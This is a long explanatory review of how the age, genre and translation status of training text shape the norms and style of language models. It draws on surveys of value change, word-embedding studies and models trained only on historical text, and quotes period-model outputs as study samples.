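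Burchell and colleagues labeled the second HPLT release with a newer classifier, which learned 25 genres from examples in 16 languages. They used it only for languages among the 100 that the underlying model covers, which excludes most of the languages in which FineWeb2 consists largely of Bible and Wikipedia text. The categories also aren't ideal for finding old-fashioned text, because the main opinion category groups sermons with reviews and opinion blogs, and genre labels don't show when a text was written.

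### What training on one genre does

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the genre of a model's training text, which they call "register", affects what the model learns. Using English text from the second HPLT release, they trained twelve small models on a single genre or subgenre each, and others on mixtures. Every model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on up to 100 billion tokens. They then tested the models on nine standard benchmarks, which cover subjects such as school science, everyday physics and social situations.

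Among models trained on a single ordinary genre, those trained on descriptions of things or people and those trained on how-to instructions did best. The model trained on opinion writing came close behind, which surprised the researchers. The one trained on news was among the worst. Song lyrics, marketing and machine-translated text produced the weakest models. Narrative text, which includes blogs and news, helped with questions about social situations but not with science.

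A model trained on a random sample of the whole corpus did better than models trained on any one of the main genres. Some mixtures of genres did better still, and adding opinion writing to a mixture of instructions and descriptions raised the average considerably. Models trained on the best mixtures also beat one trained on FineWeb, the English corpus that preceded FineWeb2.

Myntti and colleagues measured performance on benchmarks, not values. Their results show that genre affects a model, which makes it more plausible that a corpus of scripture would too, but they don't show how it would change a model's answers about working mothers or divorce. Perhaps more important, developers who chose text according to these scores would add opinion writing, including sermons, and cut back on news. They could change which norms the model learns without measuring any. It would be useful to put survey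 questions to the same models, although models this small might not answer coherently.

### Machine-translated pages

Scripture makes a corpus older in style, while machine translation tends to add recent text. When a company machine-translates its English website into dozens of languages, the pages it adds to the web keep the content and assumptions of their English-speaking authors.

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) looked for sentences that appear on the web in many languages, a sign of machine translation. In less common languages, a large fraction of all sentences had at least one translation. In a passage quoted by Techdirt, the researchers inferred that machines had produced much of the web in those languages. They also found no signs of translation in the English versions, which suggests that most of the text was originally in English.

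More recent counts cover individual languages. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MameLoshnLM*, checked the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used multilingual corpus from Common Crawl. They looked for web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic versions of the same site, ran a second language identifier over the whole collection and inspected hundreds of sites by hand. The results were:

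| Kind of document in the Yiddish part of mC4 | Share |
|---|---|
| Genuine Yiddish from known sources | 42.2% |
| Machine-translated | 29.8% |
| Hebrew mistaken for Yiddish | 21.9% |
| Other | 6.2% |

The machine-translated share is a minimum, because the "other" group includes pages that nobody traced to a source. Yiddish has around a million speakers and little presence on the web, so the figure may not hold for larger languages. Volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia told MIT Technology Review (2025) that 40% to 60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations.

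Larger languages have no comparable figures. For HPLT 3.0, native or fluent speakers of 23 languages marked documents that seemed unnatural, a category that includes obvious machine translation but also boilerplate and lists of search terms. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of unnatural documents were 24–30% for Czech, 13–23% for Japanese and 1–6% for Hindi. The category was very subjective, with one reader of Czech documents marking 34% of them as unnatural and another only 1%. Ranking languages by these numbers would therefore mostly reflect differences between the readers.

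Developers also deliberately add translations to training data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a training corpus made by translating about 155 million English web documents, or roughly 100 billion tokens, into 36 languages. The English originals come from the highest-rated part of Nemotron-CC, one of the corpora in which Thomas and colleagues found steady drift from year to year. A model trained on this corpus would learn from text of the same age in all 36 languages, which should reduce differences between them.

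In a small language, a corpus could consist mostly of the Bible and translated English marketing, with very little recent writing by the language's speakers. A model trained on it would learn from both sources, and values borrowed from English speakers could offset older ones from scripture, as in the toy example.

A translation of modern content doesn't necessarily use modern wording. For the smallest languages, developers often train translation programs on the Bible. Such a program could translate a page about smartphones into the vocabulary of the Old Testament, and a model later trained on that translation would learn to write about smartphones in the same vocabulary.

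### Dated, translated or too formal

Native speakers may find a model's writing strange because it is dated, translation-like or over-formal, and these problems have different causes. Wording is dated if people used to write that way in the same situation but no longer do. It is translation-like if it follows the patterns of another language and was never normal in this one. It is over-formal if people still write that way in contracts or textbooks, but not in messages to friends. Old training text would explain dated wording but is a less likely cause of the other two problems, although a corpus of books and scripture could make a model both formal and old-fashioned.

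Old spelling would be among the easiest signs of older training text to check, because spelling reforms have dates. A model that often wrote the German word for "that" as *daß*, which a 1996 reform changed to *dass*, would almost certainly have learned it from older text. Masculine defaults and honorifics are harder to interpret, since many people still use forms that others consider outdated. There is little direct evidence of any of these in current assistants. Most studies measure whether speakers find a model's writing natural or suited to the situation, and few compare it with human text from different decades.

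#### Translation systems trained on little text

The most striking examples of devotional wording come from small translation systems rather than assistants. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) describes one such system for Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language of South America. It translated a sentence meaning "he killed three tapirs" as "he killed three of the jesus", and its translation of a description of a man opening a door in a rock cliff had a stone coming out of a tomb. The researchers marked these as possible contamination from biblical text but were unsure about other cases, such as "washed his feet". The examples show that biblical wording can appear in translations of everyday sentences, but not how often this happens.

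The evidence from Tangkhul, a language of northeastern India, is less clear-cut. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026) reports that most of the training text came from the Tangkhul Bible, which brought in religious and archaic vocabulary and stiff, formal sentences. The system struggled with casual speech, translating a phrase meaning "Stop hanging out at night" as "No night exploration again?" The translation is wrong in tone and meaning, but it isn't archaic. A system trained on little casual language may make strange guesses without using biblical language.

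#### Ratings of assistants in Indian languages

In *The Invisible Gap* (2026), native speakers also rated general-purpose models in three Indian languages written in Latin letters. They read 24 responses per language and scored each out of 12 on five qualities. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.73 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 9.30, a gap due mainly to naturalness and how well the register suited the prompt. Unsuitable register was the most common complaint in the readers' notes. In all three languages, they described responses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as "too formal" or full of "very formal words", although the prompts were conversational.

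This is good evidence of over-formal writing, though 72 responses is a small sample to divide among several models. It doesn't show much about whether the wording is dated, because the ratings don't separate formal words from older ones, and in a language whose literary and spoken forms are far apart, a word may be both. Some responses had the opposite fault, such as an answer in Kannada that one reader called "almost English".

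*Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) found a similar pattern in Tulu, a language spoken on India's southwestern coast. The researchers put grammar notes and lists of forbidden words into the prompt to help general models write a language that barely appeared in their training data. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 4.0 out of 5, but the writing still sounded "translated". Unsuitable register was the most common type of error in 200 responses, making up 25% of all errors. The raters agreed less about register than about grammar or vocabulary, so that share is somewhat uncertain.

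The researchers attribute the register errors to the difficulty of explaining social usage in a prompt. Old Tulu text is an unlikely cause, because the models had so little Tulu to learn from. A model can evidently choose the wrong level of formality without learning it from an old corpus. The readers in this study accepted English and Kannada loanwords for things like computers and mobile phones. A model that used only Tulu words for such things could sound less modern to them, even if its grammar were perfect.

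Models are poor judges of this kind of fault, although having them do the rating would be much cheaper. In *The Invisible Gap*, a model gave 10.4 out of 12 to a response that a native reader scored at 3. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model and human ratings more systematically for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Model ratings correlated moderately with native speakers' ratings of grammar (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only weakly with their ratings of how good the Bashkir was (0.16, which could be chance). Someone who used models to search for dated wording in small languages might well find none even if it was there.

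#### Comparing word counts

Counting words avoids the need for a judge, but the texts compared must belong to the same genre. A model's news article will differ from human forum posts even if both date from the same period. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) therefore proposes collecting human and model text for the same situation and comparing how often particular linguistic features appear in each.

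Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, made a comparison of this kind with news. For each language, GPT-4.1-mini received the first half of up to 100,000 sentences published in 2020 and 2021 and wrote an ending, which Juzek compared with the journalist's own. Only the first 12 words of each ending counted. If a word appears in *c* of *N* endings, its adjusted frequency is

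ℓ = (c + ½) / (N + 1),

and its overuse score is ln(ℓ_model / ℓ_human). The added ½ prevents division by zero when journalists never used the word. "Emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human endings in English and 5,180 of the model's, for a score of about 5.75. In other words, the model used it roughly 314 times as often.

The overused words were similar across languages, and they weren't old-fashioned. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and adjectives such as "innovative" and "groundbreaking" in 18. This is strong evidence that the model uses a similar modern style across languages, but weaker evidence that it avoids dated wording, because it was continuing recent news, which gave it a clear example of current style. The method also scores any word that appears in fewer than 20 of the model's endings as zero, so it would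 miss occasional archaisms.

In Korean, this style is more likely to come from differences in how developers trained the models than from old text, because the models' preferred words changed within two years. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), models wrote summaries of academic articles. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, from 2024, used the verb for "contribute" in 77% of its summaries and the verb for "emphasize" in 35%. Two models from 2026 used these words and similar ones in only 1% to 6% of theirs and favored others, such as the verbs for "suggest" and "establish".

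The same study shows that a model can make modern writing more bookish. When a Korean model polished 60 real abstracts, the share that used a formal verb for "establish" or "bring to light" rose from 2% to 17%, while the share with a plain verb for "look at" fell from 17% to 7%. The model also shortened the abstracts by 11%, which accounts for some of the drop in the plain verb. Korean academics still use both verbs, so the edited text is more formal but not dated.

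The Yiddish that Meta's Llama 3.1 produces resembles translated web text rather than the Yiddish of an earlier generation. Everyday Yiddish contains many words of Hebrew origin. Katz and colleagues collected 5,287 sentences by native Yiddish writers, along with published English versions. Hebrew-origin words made up 6.2% of the content words in the original Yiddish, but only 1.6% when Llama translated the English versions into Yiddish. Llama often used a Germanic word instead, for example for "family", and used Hebrew-origin words mostly for names and religious terms such as "Torah". Most of the original sentences came from a journal that publishes Yiddish literature, so 6.2% may not be typical of conversation. Still, the machine-translated pages in mC4 had the same shortage, with 3.6% against 10.2% on genuine Yiddish pages.

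To make Llama's Yiddish read less like a translation, Katz and colleagues trained the model further on 915 million words of genuine Yiddish, and the share of Hebrew-origin words rose to 4.7%. The added text included a large amount of older Yiddish, since 79% of it came from digitized books, most of them from the last 100 years, and only 19% from two present-day forums. The researchers removed the dates from the forum posts to protect the writers' privacy. They tested whether the new model sounded more native, but not whether it sounded more like a forum user or a novelist of the 1930s.

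## How far social norms have moved, and whether text records it

The second claim in the chain, that norms have moved since people wrote the text, can be true for one question and false for another. If speakers of a language answer a question about divorce the same way now as in 1995, a corpus from 1995 is not outdated on that question. Surveys can test the claim directly, but it is harder to tell whether writing changed at the same time, because the people who write are a small and unusual part of any population.

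### Two survey programs

The World Values Survey, which is run roughly every five years, covers religion, family, politics and morality. For example, respondents rate how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. They also choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home, from a list that includes obedience, independence and responsibility.

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) covers 450,869 respondents in 105 countries, but only 76 of those countries took part more than once, so the survey can't show change in the other 29. Coverage of the early years is thinner: part of the analysis includes only 11 countries from the first wave, compared with 52 from the seventh. The World Values Survey dates its eighth wave to 2024–2026, so the latest results researchers have compared with models are already several years old.

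Daryani and colleagues found that the missing questions were mostly about politically and morally sensitive subjects, in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* left out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each lacked valid answers to at least one of the ten questions required for the paper's analysis.

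The International Social Survey Programme, which began in the 1980s, covers fewer countries but examines each subject in more depth. Its members choose one subject a year, such as religion or family and gender roles, and return to it about once a decade. The family questionnaire ran in 1988, 1994, 2002, 2012 and 2022, which makes it one of the better records of opinion about working mothers. Most members are European or wealthy countries and very few are African, so the survey offers little evidence on the languages whose corpora consist largely of scripture.

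### The Inglehart–Welzel map

Researchers often combine a country's answers to ten survey questions into two numbers, which they plot on a map named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel.

One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much people care about religion, obedience and the traditional family. For instance, interviewers ask whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be good, bad or something the respondent doesn't mind, and they count "good" as a traditional answer.

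The other axis runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, political participation and quality of life. Its survey questions include how happy people are, on a scale from 1 to 4, and whether homosexuality is justifiable. A country can therefore move along this axis because its people have become happier, even if they approve and disapprove of the same things as before.

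Daryani and colleagues calculate a country's score on each axis as

D = (1/k) Σ sᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where xᵢ is the country's average answer to item i, μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation among all respondents, and sᵢ is +1 or −1, so that higher scores always mean more secular or more self-expressive. The sum covers the k items on that axis. On this scale the average country is 0.40 units from the center of the map.

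The usual version of the map weights the questions statistically instead of equally. When *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* rebuilt it that way, the two axes captured 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so the map loses much of the detail. A country that grew more tolerant of homosexuality but less trusting of strangers could stay in the same place, and a model could match its position while being wrong about both attitudes.

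### How much attitudes have changed

To see whether countries were becoming more alike, Jackson and Medvedev took 40 questions that every wave included, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and measured the standard deviation of the national averages in each wave. This spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. Most of the growth on these fast-diverging questions came in the first five waves, with little after that.

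Values diverged mainly because average opinion in Europe, the Americas and Oceania moved steadily toward tolerance, while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Jackson and Medvedev found the same divergence after the 1990s among 33 countries that supplied data in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so it is unlikely to be a false trend created by changes in which countries participated.

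Outdated norms are not necessarily worst in languages with little text. The large Western European languages have a great deal of recent text, but their speakers' views on sexuality and divorce have changed so much that the older text in their corpora is badly out of date on those subjects. A corpus in an African or Asian language may be older and still closer to what its speakers think now.

The size of the problem also depends on the question. Canada and Hong Kong both had a GDP of about $25,000 per person in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020, but their values changed differently. The last two columns of this table apply the earlier toy model, in which half of a corpus dates from 2000 and half from 2020:

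| Question | Place | About 2000 | About 2020 | Answer from a half-old corpus | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (0 to 1) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.615 | 0.125 too low |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.365 | 0.075 too low |
| Is responsibility an important quality in children? | Canada | 53% | 47% | 50% | 3 points too high |
| | Hong Kong | 19% | 52% | 35.5% | 16.5 points too low |

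The error is generally the share of old text multiplied by the change in opinion since people wrote it. Views about responsibility barely moved in Canada but were among the fastest to change in Hong Kong, so equally old corpora would be nearly right for Canada and far off for Hong Kong. Similarly, the average rating of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 between Australia's first and latest surveys, but only from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan.

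Rates of change also differ between countries that share a language. The *Supporting Information for Cultural Churn*, the supplement to a study of how unstable national cultures are, scores how much a country's answers changed from one survey wave to the next on up to 145 questions. Over the same three intervals, Egypt averaged 0.075 and Jordan 0.022. An Arabic corpus from 2000 might therefore be much more outdated for Egyptians than for Jordanians. These differences make it hard to estimate change for a language from country measurements, and the norms of Arabic speakers may not have a single rate of change.

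By this index Egypt also changed far more than the United States, which averaged 0.014. This does not necessarily contradict the picture of a changing West and a stable Africa, because the index counts movement in any direction on many subjects, including swings that later reverse, while Jackson and Medvedev's continental averages follow a few questions about personal freedom. The scores are also rough, since those for 34 of the 71 countries come from a single pair of waves. Canada's very low score of 0.004, for example, covers only the change between the fourth and fifth waves.

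Data from Project Implicit, a website that tests attitudes toward social groups, show faster and more widespread change. Benedek Kurdi, Tessa Charlesworth and colleagues analyzed answers from 1.4 million visitors in 33 countries. *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (Yates, 2025) reports that the bias people admitted to fell on all five subjects between 2009 and 2019. The decline ranged from 18% for body weight to 43% for sexual orientation.

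The website also estimates implicit bias from how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs such as "thin" and "good". These results were much more mixed. Implicit bias about sexual orientation fell by 36%, but bias about age, race and body weight stayed about the same, and bias about skin tone rose by about 20%.

These participants volunteered, so they aren't nationally representative. They may have been younger and more interested in prejudice than other people in their countries. Self-selection is less of a drawback for studying web text, because people who write online are also self-selected, but the percentages still shouldn't be read as changes in a whole country's opinion. Only one of the 33 countries, South Africa, is in Africa.

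### Countries that turned back

Norms don't always move in one direction. Daryani and colleagues traced the paths of 40 countries across the Inglehart–Welzel map from about 1999 to 2023. They scored each country by dividing the straight-line distance between its first and last positions by the total distance it traveled, so a country that never changed direction would score 1. A country that moved 0.3 units one way and then 0.2 units straight back would score 0.2, because it traveled 0.5 units but ended only 0.1 from where it began.

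Because survey samples are small, some apparent turns are only noise. The researchers therefore recalculated each path many times with randomly redrawn respondents. They called a path a reversal only if nearly all of the resulting scores were below 0.5, and directional only if nearly all were above 0.7. A reversal also needed a sharp turn and had to show up on a separate index of values, which ruled out Vietnam. The results were:

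| Path | Countries |
|---|---|
| Reversal | India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea, Zimbabwe |
| Directional | Brazil, Canada, Germany, Kyrgyzstan, the Netherlands, Romania, Serbia, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
| Little change | Colombia, Cyprus, the Philippines, Russia |
| Unclear | 20 others, including China, Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States |

For half of the countries, three or four survey waves weren't enough to tell whether opinion had moved steadily or reversed. The table also doesn't show earlier changes. Russia counts as stable because its record starts in 1999, but Daryani and colleagues note that several former Soviet states had moved toward traditional and survival values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. In such a country, text from the 1980s could well be more secular than text from 2000.

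Older opinion can be less conservative on a particular question, as with army rule in Bangladesh. In Pakistan, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children rose from 32% in the first survey to 49% in the latest, while in Australia it fell from 39% to 18%. A model that learned the earlier views would portray Pakistani parents as more permissive than they are and Australian parents as stricter.

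The United States has had a recent reversal as well. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) analyzed 2.5 million American visits to Project Implicit from 2021 to 2024. Bias rose on all seven subjects studied, after falling for more than a decade and despite statistical forecasts that it would keep falling. Self-reported bias about race, skin tone, sexuality and transgender people increased by between 10% and 108%. Young people, whose bias had fallen fastest before, showed larger increases than older people. The researchers weighted the data to keep the mix of ages, races and political views constant, but the participants were volunteers.

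Reversals in public opinion make it hard to date a model from its answers. Suppose acceptance of some practice rises steadily from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2010, then falls steadily to 40% in 2020. A model that answers 40% matches both 2005 and 2020, so it could be fifteen years behind or up to date. Only questions on which opinion followed a different path could distinguish the two years.

### Measuring associations in dated text

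Nobody ran national opinion surveys in 1910, but people left plenty of text. Researchers usually look for attitudes in it using word embeddings. A program processes a large corpus and gives each word a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts, such as "France" and "Austria", end up close together. If the program learns separate vectors from each decade's text, researchers can see which words moved closer together or further apart.

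Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, did this with nine sets of vectors, one for each decade of the 20th century from the 1910s on, trained on American English texts and Google Books. They averaged the vectors of words such as "she" and "her" to get a point v_f for women, and those of words such as "he" and "him" to get a point v_m for men. The gender bias of another word with vector w is the difference between its distances from the two points:

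b(w) = ‖w − v_m‖ − ‖w − v_f‖.

A positive number means the word is closer to the words for women. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a similar technique that other researchers use to measure prejudice. They place the word for a group on a line between positive words such as "love" and negative words such as "hate".

Garg and colleagues checked their measure against the US census. In every decade, occupations with more women had more female associations in the text. Occupations' associations also became less male on average from the 1950s to the 1990s, as more women entered these jobs. The researchers also used two surveys, from 1977 and 1990, in which people rated how masculine or feminine 230 adjectives were. The ratings correlated with the adjectives' associations in text from the same decade.

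The associations changed most sharply between the 1960s and 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words about intelligence, such as "logical", became more associated with women after the 1960s, but words about appearance showed no clear trend. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 and wasn't in the top hundred by 1990, while "emotional" became more associated with women. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames also changed, from insults like "barbaric" in 1910 to newer stereotypes like "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990.

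This is good evidence that English text changes along with society over several decades, but weaker evidence that text from a given year reflects that year's attitudes. Nursing was mostly female and engineering mostly male throughout the century, so text from the wrong decade might correlate with a census almost as well as text from the right decade.

Different words for the same people can also carry attitudes from different periods. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* describes word vectors trained on each year of the New York Times. In the 2015 vectors, the words closest to "gay" included "interracial" and "couples", but those closest to "homosexual" still included "premarital" and "bestiality". A model trained on recent news could therefore respond differently depending on which word the user chose.

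### Do the years match?

A more direct test would train models on text from different decades and see which one best matches a survey from a known year. Ge, Gu and colleagues (2024) took a step toward this in *Comparing Gender Bias in Lexical Semantics and World Knowledge*. They took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained it further on about 30 million words of American text from the 1990s. They then measured the gender associations of adjectives much as Garg and colleagues had, and compared them with the 1990 survey. The extra training brought BERT closer to the survey.

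They also trained ordinary word vectors on the same text for comparison. The vectors' associations explained only about 10% of the variation in the 1990 adjective ratings, but 28% of the variation in how many women worked in each occupation. At least in this small corpus, text was a better record of who did which job than of what people thought women and men were like.

The follow-up, *When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026), trained BERT further on text from each decade from the 1910s to the 2010s. The model that best matched a survey was not always the one trained on text from the survey's decade. Adding text from later decades to a corpus that began with the 1950s did not improve the models' match with the 1950s survey. The researchers conclude that attitudes toward gender in writing go back and forth and respond late to major events.

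The comparison with occupations supports the doubt about census data. The pattern of better and worse matches across the models was nearly the same with figures from the 1950s, the 1970s or the 1990s, apart from an overall shift. The correlation is therefore not much use for dating text.

The claim about late responses is plausible, but other explanations are possible. BERT had already learned from modern text, so every model in the study mixed old and new associations. The mix of fiction, news and magazines may also differ from decade to decade. The abstract gives no correlations, and the full paper is due to appear in George Washington University's *Proceedings of the 38th North American Conference on Chinese Linguistics (NACCL-38)*. Text generators trained only on old books don't carry over associations from modern text.

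### Text in other languages

Nearly all of this evidence concerns English. The widest comparison across languages is a 2024 study led by Charlesworth, summarized in *New research finds biases encoded in language across cultures and history* (2024). The study covered 55 pairs of topics, such as rich and poor or dogs and cats, in current English text, English books from the past 200 years and texts in 53 other languages. The associations in the text matched people's implicit attitudes more closely than they matched the attitudes people reported.

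However, all the attitudes in this study came from more than 100,000 Americans, even when the text was in another language, and the 200 years of books were all in English. The study can therefore show that text in many languages shares associations with present-day Americans, but not whether Thai or Turkish writing changed when opinion in Thailand or Turkey did. The strength of the match also varied between languages, and the researchers have not yet explained why.

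If text resembles implicit attitudes more than reported ones, it may change more slowly than survey answers, and even a corpus of entirely new text could look out of date next to a survey. In the 33-country study, self-reported bias about age and body weight fell while implicit bias stayed the same.

Judging countries' attitudes by text alone might also rank them in the wrong order, even at a single point in time. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* used Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75 to measure how strongly text associates men with careers, mathematics and science, and women with family and the arts. The stereotypes were stronger in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries, many of which are also where people express the most tolerant values in surveys.

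This may be partly because the measures differ. A text can associate men with science because of who works in laboratories, even if its writer doesn't approve of the imbalance. The researchers also translated word lists from English, and the translations may suit some languages better than others. But a model learns from the associations in its training text whatever their cause, so that text could be both recent and more stereotyped than its readers' views.

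### Writers and survey respondents

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that writing from 1910 may not reflect the popular attitudes of the time. Authors had to be literate and usually needed a publisher, and editors decided what to print. The web has let many more people publish, but those who write the most are still not typical. Genre also affects which attitudes text records. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes a study of seven kinds of English text in which stereotypes about women's and men's traits were stronger in material for adults than in material for children.

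Survey respondents may hide views that they think an interviewer or researcher would dislike. Kurdi and colleagues suggest that some of the fall in self-reported bias in the United States reflects changing ideas about what it is acceptable to say. That would be a flaw in a study of private prejudice, but those ideas are much of what researchers want to measure when they study social norms, so surveys remain the better standard for deciding whether a model is out of date.

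A difference between writers and the public can look like a difference in age, as with devotional writing in the original toy example. In that example, public acceptance reaches 40% in 2010 and rises by two points a year. If the people who write in one language are ten points more accepting than the public, their text from 2010 expresses 50% acceptance, which matches the public's views in 2015. If most writing in another language comes from clergy who are ten points less accepting, its text from 2010 matches the public's views in 2005. Models trained on the two corpora would appear to be ten years apart, even though the corpora are the same age and the two populations agree. To find the cause, researchers would need to know who wrote the documents as well as when, and most web corpora don't record who wrote them.

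## Models trained only on text from one period

A corpus usually mixes old and new text, so it is hard to tell which part produced the views in a model's output. Models trained only on text from one period largely avoid this problem. If such a model produces text condemning something that people condemned in that period but accept now, its training text is the most likely source.

The largest model trained only on text from one period is talkie-1930-13b, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text stops just before the First World War. *TIMECAPSULE* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes a model trained on mostly British text up to 1875. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) uses Polish text, and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) uses Classical Chinese.

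| Model | Text | Size of corpus | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930-13b | English, before 1930 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.24 billion |
| TimeCapsule | English, 1800–1875 | 16 billion words | 1.2 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX (three models) | Polish, 1800–1918 | 3.1 billion words | 47, 107 and 349 million |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese, before 1840 | 1.28 billion characters | 983 million |

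These models differ in period, genre and size as well as language, so comparing them can't show whether old text has a larger effect in one language than in another.

### Dating and cleaning the text

Most old text comes from library scans that software converts into characters. The library's catalog supplies the date, which may not match when the text was written. Luo and colleagues found that their main source dated some journals by the year the series began, so volumes printed much later passed their date filter. They traced TypewriterLM's answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such volumes.

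Developers also search for words that nobody could have written during the period, but a match does not always mean that the text is from later. In the Polish collection, "Hitler" appeared in 331 documents and was a good sign of later text. However, the word for "telephone" appeared in more than 72,000 documents, "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and a comic story from 1905 was set in 1953. The scanning software also misread the year 1289 in an encyclopedia as 1989.

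After reading many such cases, Kocur excluded 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the text, including some duplicates. Some later text remains. The library that supplied the literary works classified them by the period of the original, so the corpus includes 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that later text from this library makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus.

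Classical Chinese texts are even harder to date, because the open collections give no publication dates and the written language changed slowly. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of 502–557. The corpus had few books from after 1644 but contained scattered 20th-century text. For the second attempt, Liu used a modern language model to date most of the books from their titles, categories, lengths and opening characters. Liu then searched for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used, and found 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic.

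Modern norms can also enter when a period-trained base model is turned into an assistant, because present-day people or models normally write the example answers. Luo and colleagues restricted each answer to words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus common words such as "the" and "this". A modern model still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples.

### Checking for later knowledge

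A model that has learned nothing about the period after its cutoff should find later events surprising. Luo and colleagues took descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia and measured each model's surprise in bits per byte, a close relative of perplexity. If a description takes up B bytes of storage and the model gives its tokens probabilities pᵢ, the surprise is

−(1/B) Σ log₂ pᵢ.

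Surprisal per byte measures how poorly a model predicts text. Unlike surprisal per token, it can be compared between models that split words differently. For the period-trained models, it began to rise around their training cutoffs, while for Llama 3.1, a modern model, it stayed nearly flat.

The researchers also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events. The best-performing version of TypewriterLM gave a correct account and the right year for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. The figures for the chat version of talkie were 34.5% and 0.0%, although its developers had seen it name the US president of 1936. TimeCapsule got no events right from either period. A low score on later events is therefore reassuring only if the model can recall earlier ones.

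The Polish model dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896, apparently treating it as the collapse of a building, and Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, as if it were a dynastic union.

Liu's tests show that a model's apparent cutoff depends on which records it was trained on. The tests used a history of the Qing dynasty, compiled after 1911, that covers events before and after 1840. To allow for passages that are hard for any model, Liu divided Lüshi-1840's surprise by a modern model's. This ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, but it was already rising in the 1820s because the court records in the corpus end in 1820. None of the tests detected the late text that the search of the corpus had found.

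Social norms that leaked in from later text would be harder to find than leaked facts. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that TypewriterLM may have absorbed social values from after 1913, and that finding them would require eliciting and judging particular answers. An answer about the Civil Rights Act plainly comes from later text, but a tolerant remark about divorce might not, since some people made such remarks before 1913.

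### Old survey questions

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie's moral judgments with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey, an American survey running since 1972. One sentence described a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could already support the household, and stopped just before the judgment. They sampled each model 25 times per sentence and used the more common verdict.

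The models gave opposing responses to 10 of the 12 sentences. Talkie's responses described spanking a misbehaving child as "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and interracial marriage as "unsuccessful" because racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage".

This is good evidence that the two models express different norms, but the figure of 10 out of 12 is a poor measure of how much they differ in general. The researchers chose contested subjects, and for the General Social Survey they favored questions on which opinion had moved a lot. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early trials, so the researchers restricted it to a positive or negative verdict. Some of the disagreements may therefore depend on views GPT-5.5 would not normally have expressed.

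Evidence that talkie's answers match opinion from its own period is weaker. On five of eight questions, its answer agreed with the majority in the oldest available Gallup poll on that question. Random guessing would match at least five more than a third of the time. The test also puts talkie at a slight disadvantage, because Gallup first asked these questions between 1936 and 1969, after the model's training text ends. The people who wrote that text may also have held different views from the general public.

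It's also unclear whether post-training affected the verdicts, because the paper describes the talkie model in the experiment as instruction-tuned in one place and not instruction-tuned in another.

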